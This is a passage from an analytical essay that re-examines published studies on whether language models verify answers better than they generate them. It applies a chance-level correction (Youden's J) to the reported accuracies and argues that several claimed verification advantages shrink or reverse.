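Correction changes both the direction and the size of these gaps. It also overturns the paper's conclusion that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap. The raw gap grows from the largest to the smallest model in each family, but the corrected gap does not, and the smaller models are worse at both verification and generation.

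The correction strengthens a finding about reasoning effort because it doubles any change in yes/no accuracy. Moving from low to medium effort raised GPT 5.4's verification accuracy by 2 points and left its generation accuracy unchanged, so the corrected gap rose from 1 to 5 points. The corrected gap moved 3 to 8 points in favour of verification for five of the six models, and 8 points in favour of generation for the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

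GPT 5.4's corrected gap is 18 points on basketball games from around 2013 but averages only 1 point overall, so it must have been close to zero or negative elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues describe three stages, starting with facts that have so little coverage in the training data that a model can neither generate nor verify them. With more coverage the model can verify a fact but not generate it, and with enough it can do both. The 2013 games fall in the middle stage, where verification looks best compared with generation.

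To show the practical value of verification, they imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games and that Alice is right. They call asking GPT 5.4 for the score "a coin flip". If GPT 5.4 instead judges both proposals, and the two verdicts are independent, it supports only Alice 70.4 percent of the time and only Bob 2.4 percent. But a wrong score generated by GPT 5.4 will rarely be the one Bob proposed, so asking for the score directly favours Alice by almost 50 points. Judging both proposals favours her by 70.4 − 2.4 = 68 points, which is exactly Youden's J. The advantage of verification is therefore the same 18 points as before.

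### Invented facts

We don't know how models encountered real facts in training, so Davidson and colleagues also taught models 150 invented ones, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact, using one small and one larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). After every pass through the training data, they tested verification and generation with questions that never appeared in training.

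Verification improved before generation in every model. The gap between the two later closed in most models but persisted throughout in Phi-4 Mini. The plots appear to show raw balanced accuracy, the measure named in the methods, so blind guessing inflates the plotted gap.

Verification still precedes generation after a linear correction, because verification accuracy was well above chance when generation accuracy was near zero. If verification accuracy were 75 percent, with chance at 50 percent, and generation accuracy were zero, the corrected gap would be 50 points instead of 75. The know-or-guess model cannot explain such a gap, but graded evidence of equal strength in both tasks can. The models may therefore have learned each fact gradually, so that the evidence was enough to verify the fact before it was enough to generate it.

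The false statements were also unusually easy to reject. To make them, the researchers replaced the invented disease with a real one and asked, for instance, whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model could get every question right by accepting any pair of invented names and rejecting any pair that mixed a real name with an invented one, without learning which drug cures which disease. The models rejected the false statements about as well before training as after it, so the improvement in verification came from accepting more of the true ones. Growing familiarity with the invented names could have produced this improvement.

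Pairing each disease with the wrong invented drug would be a stricter test. The researchers avoided this because nothing in the training data rules out a second cure, so such statements are not clearly true or false. A multiple-choice question about which drug the training texts link to the disease would avoid that problem.

In the next phase, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences. Generation accuracy fell sharply, while verification accuracy fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher value. Blind guessing would produce much of this difference, but not all, since verification accuracy levelled off higher in larger models and in those trained on the facts for longer, although the chance level was the same for all models.

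The last phase replaced the answer to each fact with a new one. The models began to generate the new answer and stopped generating the old one, but still accepted both in verification. Accepting both is consistent for some facts, since a disease can have two cures, but it makes the corrected gap depend on which false answer the test uses. A verifier that always accepts both answers but rejects every statement like the one about malaria has a J of 1 on the original test. If the test used the old answer as the false one, the verifier's J would be 0. If the model always generated the new answer, the corrected gap would then go from zero to −100 points.

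GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash show a milder form of this on real facts that change often. Davidson and colleagues asked which song held a given rank on the Billboard Hot 100 chart in a given week. The odds that a model rejected a wrong song were about 40 percent lower if the song had held that rank in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs from the week before or after.

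The paper also suggests that Song and colleagues found no gap on Natural Questions because their model had seen those facts often enough for both abilities to converge. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy of only 41 percent.

### People and models on the same test

West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models can produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading models of the time, wrote answers for 13 language tasks and separately picked the right answer from a list. Crowd workers also picked answers from the lists, and judged whether the models' answers and the human-written reference answers were acceptable. At least one model beat people at writing but trailed them at picking on ten tasks, and both models did so on seven.

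Differences in chance level cannot produce this pattern, because people and models took the same tests. If people score h and a model scores m, the difference after the guessing correction is

(h − c)/(1 − c) − (m − c)/(1 − c) = (h − m)/(1 − c).

The correction enlarges the difference but cannot change its direction. The same applies to rankings of models on a single test, such as the ranking of the news chatbots. The chance level does not cancel in comparisons between two tasks. West and colleagues also report that picking scores rise more steeply with writing scores for people than for GPT-4. That comparison needs the correction because it pools tasks with different numbers of options, from two in PIQA to five in CommonsenseQA.

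The size of the human lead in picking is also less certain because the human score on the language tasks was a majority vote of three workers, while each model answered alone. If three people are each right 90 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 97 percent of the time.

The paper's image experiments compare generation with discrimination. For generation, Midjourney drew pictures from captions. For discrimination, CLIP, a model that matches images to text, picked which of two pictures better matched a caption. The paper reports lower accuracy for generation. The next table shows the results for one version of CLIP on four sets of captions.

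| Captions | Midjourney | CLIP | Raw gap | CLIP, corrected | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85% | 86% | 1 | 71% | −14 |
| PaintSkill | 80% | 82% | 2 | 64% | −17 |
| T2ICompBench | 71% | 85% | 13 | 69% | −2 |
| DrawBench | 63% | 79% | 16 | 57% | −5 |

The correction reverses the gap on all four sets. However, Midjourney made four pictures per caption and succeeded if any of them matched. If the attempts were independent, its success rate for a single picture would be 22 to 38 percent, and CLIP would be ahead again. Success is probably correlated across pictures for the same caption, which would make the true rate higher. The published figures therefore do not show whether generation or verification was stronger.

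They also depend on the distractors. CLIP was always right when the wrong picture came from a different caption, but only 57 to 71 percent of the time when it was a failed attempt to depict the same caption. Its scores in the table average the two cases. GPT-4's accuracy at picking the right summary of a news article fell even further, from 100 percent with unrelated summaries to 19 percent with subtly false ones. That is below chance for any test with up to five options, so GPT-4 must have systematically favoured the false summaries, possibly because it had written them.

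By contrast, West and colleagues found that when GPT-4 had to write under strict constraints, such as placing given words at set positions in a sentence, it was often better at judging whether its text met the constraint than at meeting it. But where most of its texts broke the constraint, always answering "no" would also have scored well, so the accuracies alone do not show that GPT-4 could recognise its mistakes.

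### Problem difficulty, generator strength and subject

Gaps from different subjects are hard to compare even when every study reports balanced accuracy. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had GPT-4o and 14 open models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Each model then judged solutions from all 15 models, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions where possible.

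Verifiers accepted more of the correct solutions on easier problems, but the share of incorrect solutions they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty. Two models that reason at length before giving a verdict did reject more incorrect solutions on easier problems. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct solution if their own is wrong. On hard problems, 39 percent of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution.

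The generator's strength mainly affected how often the verifier rejected incorrect solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the incorrect mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made arithmetic slips, while stronger ones built consistent arguments on an early mistake. J cannot exceed the true-reject rate, so Qwen2.5-72B's J was at most 0.68 on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and 0.17 on Qwen3-32B's. A study could therefore find a large lead for verification if its wrong answers came from a weak model, and no lead if they came from a strong one.

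The number of possible answers matters too. Suppose a verifier solves a problem with accuracy v and accepts a proposed answer only if it matches its own. Its true-accept rate is v. If there are n options and wrong answers are independent and evenly spread, its false-accept rate is (1 − v)/(n − 1). Subtracting gives

J = v − (1 − v)/(n − 1) = (v − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n),

which is the verifier's own generation accuracy after the guessing correction. The corrected gap is therefore zero for any number of options, as it should be for a verifier that does nothing but solve the problem again. The raw gap is not, as the next table shows for a model that solves half of the problems.

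| Possible answers | Generation, raw | Balanced accuracy | Raw gap | Both scores after correction | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 63% | 13 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 67% | 17 | 33% | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 72% | 22 | 44% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 75% | 25 | 50% | 0 |

*Variation in Verification* uses text-reasoning problems that mostly have three or four options, knowledge questions that have up to ten, and open-ended mathematics problems. A larger raw gap in mathematics would therefore not show that mathematics is easier to check. In text reasoning and general knowledge, the generation score also needs a correction for guessing.

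The formula also explains why balanced accuracy fell below 50 percent on hard text-reasoning problems. Zhou and colleagues explain that a verifier that always reaches a wrong answer rejects every correct solution. With three options, it also accepts half of the incorrect solutions, because there are only two wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy is 25 percent and its J is −0.5, the same as the corrected score of a generator that is always wrong.

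For mathematics, the paper gives approximate accuracies for two models, which are enough to calculate corrected gaps. It measures a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it on average.

| Verifier | Average solve rate of the problems | Generation | Balanced accuracy | Raw gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20–30% | 40% | 70% | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20–30% | 60% | 70% | 10 | −20 |
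| Qwen3-32B | 40–50% | 80% | 75% | −5 | −30 |

Verification does not lead in any row after the correction. If Qwen3-32B had graded evidence of equal strength in both tasks, verification would still be ahead after the correction when the possible answers are unlimited. Verification was not ahead, so Qwen3-32B was worse at judging these solutions than its own problem-solving would suggest. The model may make some of the same mistakes as the models it checks, or accept wrong solutions because they are well argued.
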